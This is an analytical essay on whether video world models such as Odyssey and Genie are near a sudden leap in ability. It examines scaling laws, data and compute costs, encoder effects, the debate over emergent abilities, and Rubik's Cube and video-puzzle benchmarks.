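Premise 2 describes a single success. Language models improved enormously with scale, but Odyssey-2 Pro's resemblance to GPT-2 does not establish that it will improve in the same way. Many technologies have looked promising, attracted money and then improved slowly, and they too would have resembled GPT-2 early on. To learn much from the resemblance, a forecaster would need to know how often such technologies go on to make an advance like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

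Parker-Holder's account of 2022 offers part of an answer. His team reasoned from two cases, language and images, that video and then interactive video would follow, and both did. The team also committed several years of work to this guess, which makes it better evidence than an analogy drawn afterwards. Still, he told the story in 2025, after Genie 3 had succeeded, and teams whose guesses failed are interviewed less often. His team also predicted only that such models would become possible, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of a sudden rise in what they can do.

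Supporters disagree about which stage in the history of language models world models have now reached. In June 2026, Hawke said they were in "the GPT-2 era". A few weeks earlier, Parker-Holder had told heise online, "Compared to LLMs, we are in 2021", which is after GPT-3. Ming-Yu Liu, a vice president at Nvidia, told Goldman that a "ChatGPT moment" was near for physical AI, meaning AI that acts in the real world. OpenAI promoted the first Sora in 2024 as a step towards simulating the world, and *Thinking with Video* treats that model as the "GPT-1 moment" for video.

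The forecast depends heavily on which analogy is used. ChatGPT appeared between 11 and 23 months after any given point in 2021, so if May 2026 corresponds to 2021, the world-model counterpart of ChatGPT is due between April 2027 and April 2028. Cameron instead compares January 2026 to the release of GPT-2, which puts the counterpart in late 2029. Both men work on leading systems, but their analogies give dates at least a year and a half apart, so neither analogy can support a forecast that depends on the year.

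The history itself is also disputed, because some of the sudden gains in language may have come from how researchers scored the tests. If language ability really rose smoothly, then video models that followed the same path would also improve smoothly, and the argument would no longer justify the word "rapidly".

### More chips, more video

Premise 4 is about supply. Goldman reports that training world models takes far more computing power than training today's language models, and that video is harder to collect and label than text. Running them is also expensive. Cameron has said that each Odyssey-2 user needs a dedicated Nvidia H200 chip, at up to $40,000 each. Investors put $3 billion into world models in the first half of 2026, according to Masters of Scale's *What comes after large language models (Odyssey's Oliver Cameron)*. At $40,000 each, that would buy enough chips to serve about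 75,000 people at a time.

That limits adoption more than ability, and the limit may already be easing. In June, Hawke's audience played a generated multiplayer game that ran on a single chip of an earlier type, which he priced at about $1.50 an hour. Odyssey is also trying to get more useful data from each hour of play. In its PROWL project, an agent searches a learned version of Minecraft for situations that the world model gets wrong, and the model then trains on those failures. Air Street Press reports a clear improvement but gives no figure.

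Cameron wrote in February 2026 that world models stayed stable for only about a minute, but he expected the remaining gaps to close quickly because so much talent, compute and capital was going into the field. Money can buy larger training runs. Whether those runs close the gaps depends on how steeply error falls as compute and data grow, and on how much useful video there is. Premise 4 therefore needs figures from scaling studies.

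### Interested witnesses

Most of the people quoted here have a commercial interest in the field. Odyssey raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion on 17 June 2026, days after Hawke's talk. The firm that published the account of the talk had invested in Odyssey's first funding round. Wiedemer and colleagues work for the company that makes Veo, and Liu's employer sells the chips these models use. In *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)*, Hawke (2026) treats the growing number of clever people in the field as a meaningful sign, but funding also attracts people to a field.

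Demonstrations come from the same companies. Odyssey labels the clips in its announcements as generated in real time, so viewers can learn how fast the model is but not how many other runs went wrong. That omission matters for judging drift, because if one session in ten stays stable for two minutes, a company can still publish many stable two-minute clips by leaving out the rest.

None of this makes the argument false. Developers have unpublished results and may know more about the next model than any critic. They also say things that don't help sales. Parker-Holder admits that motion tends to fade in Genie 3's busier scenes, and Hawke recommends conventional simulation software to anyone who needs an exact model of turbulent flow. Critics can have stakes too. LeCun launched AMI Labs in March 2026 to build a different kind of world model, and Goldman reports that he has raised roughly $1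 billion.

The best remedy for selected clips is to let outsiders use the model. Wiedemer and colleagues used versions of Veo that anyone could pay for, published their prompts and listed failures. This allowed Guo and colleagues to test the same model within weeks and reach a less favorable conclusion. Odyssey has opened its models to developers, so outsiders can now run sessions that the company didn't choose.

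## How prediction error falls with compute and data

Before paying for a large training run, a developer can train several small models, measure their validation loss and extrapolate. The curve that fits the measurements is a scaling law, and it usually has the form

L(x) = L₀ + A x^(−a)

Here x is the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the training compute, whichever the developer is increasing. L(x) is the validation loss at that scale, and L₀ is the floor, the loss that would remain however large x became. A is the gap between the loss and the floor when x = 1, and the exponent a determines how fast that gap shrinks as x grows. To halve the gap, the developer has to multiply x by 2^(1/a). If x is compute, that means 4 times as much when a is 0.5, about 100 times as much when a is 0.15, and about a million times as much when a is 0.05. *From Approximation to Emergence*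 (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, notes that the exponent is small in many language-model experiments, so even a very large increase in compute may lower the loss only modestly.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the gap follows a straight line, with no sudden acceleration in progress. With an exponent of 0.15, a developer who multiplied compute by ten every year would close about 29% of the remaining gap each year. So the loss curve alone doesn't justify the word "rapidly" in the argument for a near threshold. Any sudden rise would have to occur in abilities that the loss measures only indirectly.

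### Fits from 2020 to 2024

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the formula to several kinds of data at OpenAI, including video. They had about 100 hours of web video, which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. An encoder turned each frame into 256 tokens, and a transformer predicted the tokens of 16 frames one after another. With compute C in PF-days, the result was

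L(C) = 0.95 + (C / 0.000022)^(−0.14)

The formula gives a loss of about 1.17 at 1 PF-day, 1.11 at 10 and 1.07 at 100. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 4 or 5% but reduces its gap above the floor by 28%. Henighan and colleagues interpret the floor as the randomness in the data, which no model could predict, and the gap as what the model has yet to learn.

Three years later, the self-driving company Wayve applied the method to a world model. *GAIA-1* (2023) describes a model with 6.5 billion parameters, trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. Wayve fitted a curve to the losses of models with 10 to 10,000 times fewer parameters, using less than a twentieth of the compute, and the curve closely predicted the large model's final loss. Wayve concluded that more data and compute could improve the model substantially. This conclusion follows from the fit, although the company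 was assessing its own product.

In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024), Pearce, Rashid and colleagues at Microsoft used 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game, to study how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. When the encoder turned each frame into 256 tokens, the best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best amount of data as C^0.51, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore called for about three times as much of each, as in language models. With 540 tokens per frame, the exponents were 0.62 and 0.37, which favours larger models. The group then trained a model of 894 million parameters with ten times the compute of the runs used in the fit. The best model size and amount of data matched the forecast well, but the loss was slightly worse than forecast, perhaps because the settings had not been tuned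 for such a large run.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, found that video diffusion transformers are more sensitive than language models to the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples each step uses). After modelling both, they predicted the loss of two larger models to within 0.03% and 0.15%. But they worked at low resolution, on models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and they caution that larger models may need a new fit.

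### More than 200 driving models

In August 2026, a group at valeo.ai, a research laboratory in Paris, published a much larger set of runs. *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200 training runs with models of 11 sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The models trained on front-camera footage from 28 countries, cut into 2.5-second clips. Each model received the first frame of a clip and learned to generate the rest by flow matching. The models generate clips, and only a later round of training taught some of them to follow a given route, so the study is about video prediction and not live interaction.

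To measure the effect of size, the group trained 72 models on 10 million clips each, counting repeats, and kept the lowest loss at every size. The fitted law is

L(N) = 0.0595 + 0.1041 N^(−0.2125)

The paper defines N as the number of parameters, but its formula matches the published losses only if N is in millions. For the smallest model, N = 1.6 gives a predicted loss of 0.1537, close to the measured 0.1528, while N = 1,600,000 would give 0.0645.

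| Parameters | Measured loss | Loss from the formula | Measured gap above 0.0595 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 0.1528 | 0.1537 | 0.0933 |
| 19.7 million | 0.1153 | 0.1148 | 0.0558 |
| 134.9 million | 0.0967 | 0.0963 | 0.0372 |
| 1.14 billion | 0.0828 | 0.0829 | 0.0233 |
| 9 billion (not used in the fit) | 0.0781 | 0.0746 | 0.0186 |

With this exponent, halving the gap takes about 26 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.2125)). Starting from the 1.14-billion-parameter model, a developer would need about 30 billion parameters to lower the loss to 0.071, and nearly 800 billion to halve the gap again.

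Longer training quickly closes the gap between a model's loss and its floor, the lowest loss it can reach at its size, but a model may already be close to that floor. When Besnier and colleagues held a model's size fixed and increased the number of clips, the exponent averaged 0.74, so about 2.5 times as many clips halved the gap. The largest model in the fit had a floor of 0.078, only 0.005 below its loss after 10 million clips. By the fitted formulas, doubling its training would lower the loss by about 0.002 and doubling its size by about 0.003, for roughly the same compute. Longer training is therefore the better choice for a developer who can't run a bigger model, while a developer with a growing budget has reason to increase the size too.

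### What an error of 3.6% means

A third law uses the best model at each compute budget:

L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955 C^(−0.15443)

Here C is in trillions of operations. With this exponent, halving the gap takes about 89 times as much compute. From this law, Besnier and colleagues predicted a loss of 0.0753 for a model with 9 billion parameters trained on about 10 million clips, a run of roughly 17 PF-days. They then trained the model on 12 million clips and measured a loss of 0.0781, so the prediction was 3.6% below the measured loss. The size law had predicted 0.0746, which was 4.5% below it.

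The error is only 3.6% largely because most of the loss is a floor that scaling does not reduce. Even a forecast of no improvement over the 1.14-billion-parameter model, 0.0828, would have been only 6% off. Comparing the actual gain with the expected gain is more useful. The compute law predicted that loss would fall by 0.0075 from the smaller model to the larger one, but it fell by 0.0047. That is 63% of the gain predicted by the compute law and 57% of the gain predicted by the size law, even though the larger model trained on slightly more clips than planned.

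Besnier and colleagues suspect that the learning rate kept the large model's loss above the forecast. They had to cut the rate to a tenth partway through because training had become unstable, and Yin and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible. Besnier and colleagues also fitted a curve to the large model's own training, which gave a loss of 0.0748 after endless training. They take its closeness to the forecast of 0.0753 as independent confirmation, but this is a weak argument because the forecast was for about 10 million clips. By their own curve, the model would reach 0.0753 only after roughly 160 million clips, 13 times as many as it saw. Better settings might have closed the gap, or the true curve might flatten above a billion parameters. One run isn't enough to tell which, and the group says that models of 3 or 4 billion parameters would help.

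Besnier and colleagues measured video quality using four statistical distances between generated and real clips, where lower is better. The 9-billion-parameter model beat the 1.14-billion-parameter model on three of the four before the route training and on all four afterwards. But neither a low video loss nor a realistic picture shows that a robot could act on the prediction, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Video Generation for Self-Evolving World Models*.

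### How often a model can see the same clip

The 9-billion-parameter model trained on the whole collection about twice. To test how much the variety of footage mattered, Besnier and colleagues trained the 135-million-parameter model on 12.5 million clips each time, drawn from smaller and smaller pools. Cutting the unique footage 100-fold, from 5,500 hours to 55, raised the loss only from 0.0939 to 0.0980, although the model trained on each clip nearly 200 times. At 5.5 hours, with nearly 2,000 repeats, the loss rose sharply.

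The group describes repeating footage up to about 200 times as harmless, which is too strong. The increase of 0.0041 is nearly as large as the whole improvement from 1.14 billion to 9 billion parameters. By the size law, making the model 40% smaller would have about the same effect. Still, it is remarkable that removing 99% of the footage does no more damage than that. The proposed explanation is that flow matching adds fresh noise to a clip each time, so each repeat is a slightly different training example.

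A larger model may tolerate repetition less well, because it has more capacity to memorise individual clips and gains from longer training, which means more repeats of the same collection. Besnier and colleagues expect new footage to matter again at that point. The type of video probably matters too. Roads look fairly similar, and the test clips came from the same countries and cameras as the training clips. Fifty-five hours might cover much of what a windscreen camera records, but it would be a tiny sample of what a general world model has to portray.

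*μ₀* (2026) also reports small gains from more data. Its model predicts how points move through a scene and doesn't generate video. Training on 20 times as much data reduced the error in the predicted paths by 5 to 7%. Increasing the model's size from 342 million to 2.59 billion parameters reduced it by 7 to 11%.

### The floor depends on the method

Researchers infer the floor from the shape of the curve rather than measuring it directly, and different formulas can give very different answers. The clearest example is from *RoboJEPA*, a study of JEPAs, which predict representations instead of pictures. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters at Meta on recordings of 12 kinds of robot. They fitted four formulas to the errors of the models with up to 2 billion parameters, then checked which formula best predicted the errors of the models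 with 4 and 8 billion.

A curved version of the standard power law, L(C) = E + A C^(α − γ ln C), gave more accurate forecasts. Here E is the floor, and the exponent changes with compute. The curved version reduced the forecasting error from 0.0020 to 0.0006 on recordings of a real robot, and from 0.0037 to 0.0014 on simulated kitchens. In its fitted curves, prediction error approaches the floor faster as compute grows, but the floor is higher than under the standard law. For the simulated kitchens, the standard law put the floor at 0.075 and the curved one at 0.171. The curved version therefore suggested that the largest models had almost no room left to improve, although a developer relying on the standard law would expect plenty.

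Yet Zholus and colleagues lowered the fitted floor by changing how they trained their models. When they extended the training rollouts from two steps to ten and added sharper images late in training, both the floor and the build-up of errors over a rollout fell. The floor therefore depends on the particular combination of data, encoder and training method. The choice of encoder also affected whether forecasting worked at all, since the models scaled predictably with one version of Meta's encoder but not with its predecessor.

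These are not generative models, so the numbers don't apply to Genie or Odyssey. Forecasters would still have the same difficulty choosing a formula for those models. A similar problem arises in fitting growth over time, where the result can depend on which years the forecaster includes.

### Why losses from different encoders don't compare

Most world models predict latents, so their loss is in the encoder's units. Halving every number the encoder outputs would cut the squared error of the same predictions by 75%. Developers usually standardise the scale, but the loss also depends on how much detail the encoder keeps and how it arranges that detail.

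Comparing per-token error floors between encodings can be misleading. Henighan and colleagues encoded the same images as either 256 or 1,024 tokens. The fitted floor was 3.99 per token for the shorter code and 3.07 for the longer one, which makes the longer code look easier to predict. But over a whole image, the longer code has the higher floor, at about 3,140 compared with 1,020.

Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, tested the effect of the encoder. An ordinary encoder learns only to preserve what the decoder needs to redraw the frame. They trained theirs to also make each latent easy to predict from the previous one and the robot's action. Their decoder could also see an earlier frame, so the latents didn't need to repeat an unchanging background. They then trained the same world model on each set of latents with the same budget.

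With one version of the new encoder, the error in predicting the next latent fell by 80%, from 0.232 to 0.046. For scenes like those in training, the pixel error of the finished video fell only from 14.34 to 14.28, a change smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Comparing latent losses alone would therefore have overstated the improvement in video of these scenes.

The new latents did help in harder conditions, reducing pixel error by 24% on unfamiliar robot set-ups and by 18% at the end of the longest rollouts. The world model trained on them also matched the ordinary one's final score on a measure of visual similarity with less than a seventh of the training compute. The tests covered only robot videos, and the advantage in long rollouts shrank when Scardecchia and Yang tried a larger world model. But the study suggests that a scaling law fitted with one encoder can underestimate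 what the next generation of models will achieve with the same compute.

### Hours of video

Premise 4 of the argument holds that data and compute can keep growing. Academic and industrial researchers have published enough to show where the well-documented studies stand:

| Study | Training video | Largest run, in PF-days |
|---|---|---|
| *GAIA-1* | 4,700 hours of driving in London | About 90, estimated from the published settings |
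| Pearce and colleagues | 8.6 years, or about 75,000 hours, of one game | About 18 |
| Besnier and colleagues | 5,500 hours of driving in 28 countries | About 20 |
| Zholus and colleagues | 15,022 hours of robot video | About 1,100 |

The companies behind the leading interactive models reveal much less, and Odyssey hasn't published a number of hours. Movie Gen, Meta's 2024 clip generator, gives some indication of commercial scale. It had 30 billion parameters and trained on 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Yin and colleagues. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a month on that cluster would be about 74,000 PF-days, hundreds of times the compute behind *GAIA-1*. The actual run may have been shorter or longer.

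Raw footage is unlikely to be the main limit for general video, since the web holds vastly more than these studies used. Footage with a record of the actions is scarcer. Pearce and colleagues had controller inputs because the game's developer collected them from players under its user agreement. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public collections and still had only 6,692 hours of robot activity, which yielded 15,022 hours of video because several cameras filmed some sessions. Driving companies also face privacy law and high collection costs.

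A narrow model can work with much less data and compute. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) calls the data and compute needs of most leading models prohibitive, and describes a model trained on a single day of carefully chosen play from one game. This result is useful to a studio that wants to simulate its own game, but it doesn't show how to train a general world model on a small dataset.

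### The price of halving the gap

The valeo.ai compute law gives a rough idea of what money can buy. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A PF-day then costs about $120. Starting from the 17 PF-days planned for the 9-billion model, each further row of this table halves the gap above the fitted floor of 0.0522:

| Compute, in PF-days | Loss from the compute law | Cost of the run |
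|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.075 | $2,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.064 | $180,000 |
| 130,000 | 0.058 | $16 million |
| 12 million | 0.055 | $1.4 billion |

These figures extrapolate the law to about 700,000 times the compute of a run that already did worse than the law predicted, and they leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, so they are not forecasts for any real model. Commercial models also work at higher resolutions, which costs more per second of video. But costs would rise in a similar pattern for any exponent near 0.15. A university can afford the first halving of error, and a well-funded start-up can afford the second. The third would cost nearly half of the $3 billion that investors put into the whole field in the first half of 2026, and a fourth would cost about $125 billion. A company whose training runs already use as much compute as a month on Movie Gen's cluster has made most of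 the improvement available at low cost.

If Odyssey's models follow a similar law, the tenfold increase that Cameron reports between Odyssey-2 Pro and Odyssey-2 Max closed only about 30% of the gap. Nobody outside the company can check whether they follow such a law.

Such runs would also need more data. If data grew with compute as it did for Pearce and colleagues' 256-token models, the run in the last row would require nearly 7 million hours of video, counting repeats. If a large model could usefully train on each clip 200 times, about 33,000 hours of distinct footage would be enough, which a large driving company could plausibly collect. If it could usefully train on each clip only five times, it would need about 1.3 million hours. Running Besnier and colleagues' repetition test on a much larger model would therefore help forecast progress.

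Cheaper chips and better methods would lower all these costs, and a gain like Scardecchia and Yang's may be easier to achieve than a sevenfold increase in spending. The argument that a threshold is near therefore doesn't depend on compute alone. But if most of the improvement comes from new methods, the smooth trends in scaling laws are a poor guide to its timing, because no known formula predicts when researchers will find a better encoder.

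### Paying for every frame

An interactive model also has to generate every frame in real time for as long as someone plays. The computation per frame grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Under the valeo.ai size law, halving the gap through size alone would therefore require about 26 times as much computation for every second of play.

Hawke estimated $1.50 an hour for Odyssey's demonstration. Multiplying that by 26 gives $39 an hour, but the monthly price he suggested works out at only $2 to $3 per hour of play. The larger model would also have to run across many chips and still finish each frame on time.

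Developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model. Yin and colleagues calculated that, at a large compute budget, a model with about 40% fewer parameters could reach nearly the same loss as one chosen with poorly tuned settings, and would take about 40% less compute to run. Scardecchia and Yang's model needed only two noise-removal steps to beat the visual similarity score of an ordinary model using ten. Odyssey already trains its models to use few steps, so it may already have some of that saving. A developer can also train a small model for much longer than would be efficient if only training compute mattered, because the extra training happens once and the smaller model then saves compute on every frame. The lowest error a small model can reach still limits its quality, so live worlds may improve more slowly than finished clips even when both come from the same research.

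## Whether lower error brings sudden new abilities

A lower validation loss matters to users only if the model gets better at something they want, such as remembering what is behind a door or finishing a puzzle. The loss falls smoothly with scale, but an ability might still improve suddenly. Premise 2 of the argument for a near threshold relies on such sudden improvements in language models. Researchers have argued about these improvements since 2022.

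### The dispute over language models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, scores on tests of such an ability stay close to guessing, then rise steeply. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 270 PF-days of training. Asking a model to write out its reasoning helped with maths problems only in models trained with more than 1,000 PF-days.

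One of their examples shows how easily people can misread the flat part of the line. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected its design was the cause and suggested trying a bidirectional model. Google's PaLM later beat guessing with a broadly similar design and about eight times the compute. The next smaller PaLM had used about a tenth of that compute, so nobody could tell whether performance rose suddenly or steadily between the two.

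Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Some tests give a point only if the whole answer is right, so a model that gets most of a sum right scores the same as one that writes nonsense. When they replotted the results with scores that change continuously, most of the curves became smooth. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

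Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks, small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their test scores stayed flat. But they considered all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested.

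### Nine steps in a row

Suppose a task has nine steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model's chance of succeeding is its chance of getting one step right, raised to the ninth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all nine right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 63% |
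| 98% | 83% |
| 99% | 91% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 70% barely changes the final score, while raising it from 90% to 98% more than doubles it. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

How sudden the rise looks when plotted against compute depends on how fast the errors fall. To go from finishing 10% of the time to finishing 90% of the time, the model has to cut its error per step from about 23% to 1.2%, a factor of 19. If the error shrinks in proportion to compute, that takes 19 times the compute, which a developer might add in one generation of models. If it shrinks with an exponent of 0.15, like the loss of the driving models, it takes about 400 million times the compute. A longer task delays the rise but makes little difference to how sudden it is, since with 100 steps the error still has to fall by a factor of about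 22. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore hide early progress, but it can't make slow improvement look sudden as compute grows.

A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter a great deal to a user. Suppose a player in a generated world has to carry nine objects across a river and can't win if the model loses any of them. If the model keeps each object 90% of the time, most attempts fail through no fault of the player's. At 98%, most succeed, which could affect whether people return the game or recommend it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on one measure and climbs steadily on another. The jump is real for the player, but the steady measure is more useful to a forecaster because it gives warning.

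The calculation is only a guide, since real steps differ in difficulty and errors tend to cluster. When they do, a model will finish more often than the table shows.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

Some jumps remain when researchers use a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of language models at many points during training, on two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions. The tests measured the share of correct answers and two continuous quantities, the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. If the same held for video, a forecaster could use the smooth loss curve to predict when a model would reach that level,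 but would first have to know the level.

A task can also require a strict minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a certain number of layers. Changing how the task is scored would not remove that threshold. It is much harder to say whether any task a world model must perform has such a minimum and, if so, whether today's large models are still below it.

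Chance in training may also cause sudden jumps in ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. On an addition task with longer numbers than those in training, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous measure. If larger models merely have a better chance of landing in the good cluster, the average over many runs would rise smoothly, but a company that can afford only one large run would see a result from one cluster or the other.

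### A Rubik's Cube with an exact answer

These studies are about text. The most direct test for video is in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026). Guo, Wu and colleagues (a different group from the Guo and colleagues who built the MME-CoF benchmark) trained models to show a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube being turned nine times.

The camera shows three faces of the cube, so 12 of its 24 stickers are visible. Each video starts with a solved cube. The model receives the first frame and a list of the nine turns, and must generate the remaining 80 frames, a little over three seconds of video. A turn can carry a sticker out of view, and a later turn can bring it back somewhere else, so the model has to keep track of the hidden faces. The starting position and the turns determine every later state of the cube, so a program can read the colours from the generated picture after each turn and compare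 them with the right ones, without a human or language model judging the result.

Frame accuracy is the share of the nine checked frames in which all 12 visible stickers are right. Full-trajectory accuracy is the share of videos in which all nine frames are right. The group trained models of seven sizes, from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 8 million videos each, with no repeats. At every size, they trained both a bidirectional model and an autoregressive one that generates one latent frame at a time.

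The autoregressive models did far better than the bidirectional models, none of which produced a fully correct video in any test. That is mildly encouraging for interactive world models, which also have to generate frames in order. However, the tested models were given all nine turns in advance, and a live model wouldn't be.

| Training of the autoregressive model | Frame accuracy, 70 million parameters | Frame accuracy, 1 billion parameters |
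|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 PF-days | 44.6% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 million videos | 41.0% | 3.7% |
| 5 million videos | 52.6% | 71.0% |
| 3.14 PF-days | Not reported | 83.7% |

The billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 4% to 71% while its training data grew by a factor of a little over three. But the 70-million-parameter model had already passed 40% with much less compute, so the best accuracy available at each compute budget rose more gradually. The larger model took a long time to catch up with the smaller one before overtaking it. A developer who trained only one large model could mistake its jump in accuracy for a new ability, but training several sizes would prevent that mistake.

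The size of the delay may partly reflect the training settings. The group chose the learning rate and batch size using a model of 35 million parameters, then used them for every model size. Yin and colleagues found that video transformers are sensitive to both settings, so a better-tuned large model might have caught up sooner.

### A lower loss and a worse cube

After training on 1.5 million videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower validation loss than the 70-million-parameter model, but about a tenth of the smaller model's frame accuracy. So the ability did not appear at a single level of loss, whereas the ability to answer the exam questions seemed to. A falling loss generally went with rising accuracy within one model, but loss was a poor guide to accuracy across models of different sizes.

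Even at a fixed size, small differences in loss could go with large differences in accuracy. In an early comparison, Guo, Wu and colleagues trained three autoregressive models of about 95 million parameters on the same million videos, varying only how many layers the models had and how wide those layers were:

| Shape of model | Validation loss | Turns followed correctly | Frame accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
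| 22 narrow layers | 0.00223 | 17% | 4% |
| 14 medium layers | 0.00188 | 72% | 24% |
| 10 wide layers | 0.00186 | 91% | 37% |

The last two differ by only 1% in loss but by 13 percentage points in frame accuracy. A forecaster who predicted the loss to within 1%, which would be excellent by the standards of scaling laws, still couldn't have predicted how well the model would track the cube.

The mismatch makes sense because the loss covers single predictions from real frames, averaged over the entire picture, while the accuracy test uses rollouts and depends on a few coloured squares. The models learned early to draw a convincing cube. In one example from a 270-million-parameter model, the shape was right after 0.034 PF-days, but the model needed 17 times as much compute before it first got every sticker right after four turns.

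Further experiments helped to locate the difficulty. The logic of the cube wasn't the problem, because a transformer with 2.8 million parameters, trained with about 0.0004 PF-days of compute, was right after 20 turns in 99.9% of cases when it worked with lists of colours instead of pictures. Understanding the instructions wasn't the main problem either. In a test of an earlier model, the ninth turn was the requested one 81% of the time, but the stickers were all right only 0.3% of the time, so the model was usually making the requested turn on a cube whose stickers were already wrong.

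The hidden faces caused many of the errors. When Guo, Wu and colleagues showed all six faces, the frame accuracy of a 270-million-parameter autoregressive model rose from 35% to 93%, even though it had to get 24 stickers right. Drift, the build-up of the model's earlier mistakes, caused some of the remaining errors. After training on 5 million videos, the billion-parameter model got only 10% of frames right after the ninth turn, but 45% when it received the true video up to just before that turn.

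This last result is relevant to the nine-step calculation. The same model's frame accuracy averaged 71%, which hides how much it fell towards the end. Average accuracy over a short rollout may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy over a longer one.

### What 98% accuracy would cost

The group also extrapolated to 98% accuracy. They took the best result at each level of compute and fitted the formula

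1 − a = A C^(−α)

where a is the accuracy, C is compute in PF-days, and A and α are constants. This is the same kind of curve as a scaling law for loss, with a floor of zero. They fitted it once to the middle third of the results and once to the final third, and calculated the compute at which each curve would reach 98%:

| Measure | PF-days, from the middle third | PF-days, from the final third |
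|---|---|---|
| Frame accuracy, autoregressive | 420,000 | 24 |
| Full-trajectory accuracy, autoregressive | 140 trillion | 250 |
| Frame accuracy, bidirectional | 22 million | 220 trillion |

At the earlier estimate of $120 per PF-day, reaching 98% frame accuracy with an autoregressive model would cost either about $3,000 or about $50 million. For full trajectories, the higher figure would be more than a hundred times the world's annual economic output. The group calls these numbers illustrative and warns against using them as budgets.

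The two autoregressive curves for frame accuracy cross at about 1.8 PF-days, and the largest run used 3.14. The more hopeful estimate seems to rest mostly on results spanning less than a doubling of compute, probably from the largest model while it was still improving quickly. Smaller models slowed down after that stage. The 120-million-parameter model, for example, gained only about one percentage point between 5 million and 8 million videos. A model larger than the billion-parameter one might continue the trend, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

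Both autoregressive fits predict that generating fully correct trajectories takes more compute than reaching high frame accuracy. This ordering is more reliable than any of the specific estimates, because getting every frame of a video right is a stricter requirement than high average accuracy.

### Teaching the state directly

A different kind of training let a small model match a much larger one. Guo, Wu and colleagues also trained a 20-million-parameter model to predict the colours of all 24 stickers as it generated the video, and its predictions for the visible stickers fed back into the video generation. The true colours were available for comparison during training, but in the test the model had only its own predictions.

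After 3 million videos, the small model's frame accuracy was 67.3% with this help and 31.1% without it. An ordinary model with 550 million parameters reached 67.1%, but needed 30 times as much training compute. If someone published the small model one month and the improved version the next, a graph of accuracy over time would show an apparent breakthrough, even though scale did not cause the improvement.

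The method depends on knowing what the hidden state is. That is possible for a cube with 24 stickers and six colours, but nobody can list everything that matters in a kitchen or a street. The group acknowledges that its handmade description may not transfer to other cases. Still, the result gives some support to LeCun's view that a model should predict a useful description of the world before, or instead of, its appearance. It also suggests that a sudden improvement in world models might come as easily from better training targets as from larger models.

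### More examples and more kinds of puzzle

The cube study used a single task and varied model size and the amount of training. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (February 2026) covers many tasks but keeps the model fixed. Its dataset, VBVR, has 150 kinds of visual puzzle and about a million video clips. For each puzzle, a program generates the starting picture and works out the right answer, so written rules can score the results. In one task, a coloured dot has to collect a key in a maze and take it to the matching door. Moving properly through the maze earns 30% of the marks, collecting the key 35%, reaching the door 25% and following the right order 10%.

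The researchers further trained Wan 2.2, an open video model, on up to 500,000 clips. They then tested it on new examples of 50 kinds of puzzle that the training data covered (in-domain tasks) and on 50 kinds that it did not cover (out-of-domain tasks). A perfect score is 1.

| Training clips | In-domain score | Out-of-domain score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
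| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 300,000 | 0.763 | 0.601 |
| 400,000 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| People | 0.960 | 0.988 |

The model improved considerably on unfamiliar puzzles and overtook Sora 2, which scored 0.523 on them. The paper calls this an early sign of "emergent generalization". The ability is emergent in the sense that it transferred to new tasks, not that it appeared suddenly. The first 100,000 clips brought more than three-quarters of the total gain on both kinds of puzzle, and there was almost no further progress after 200,000.

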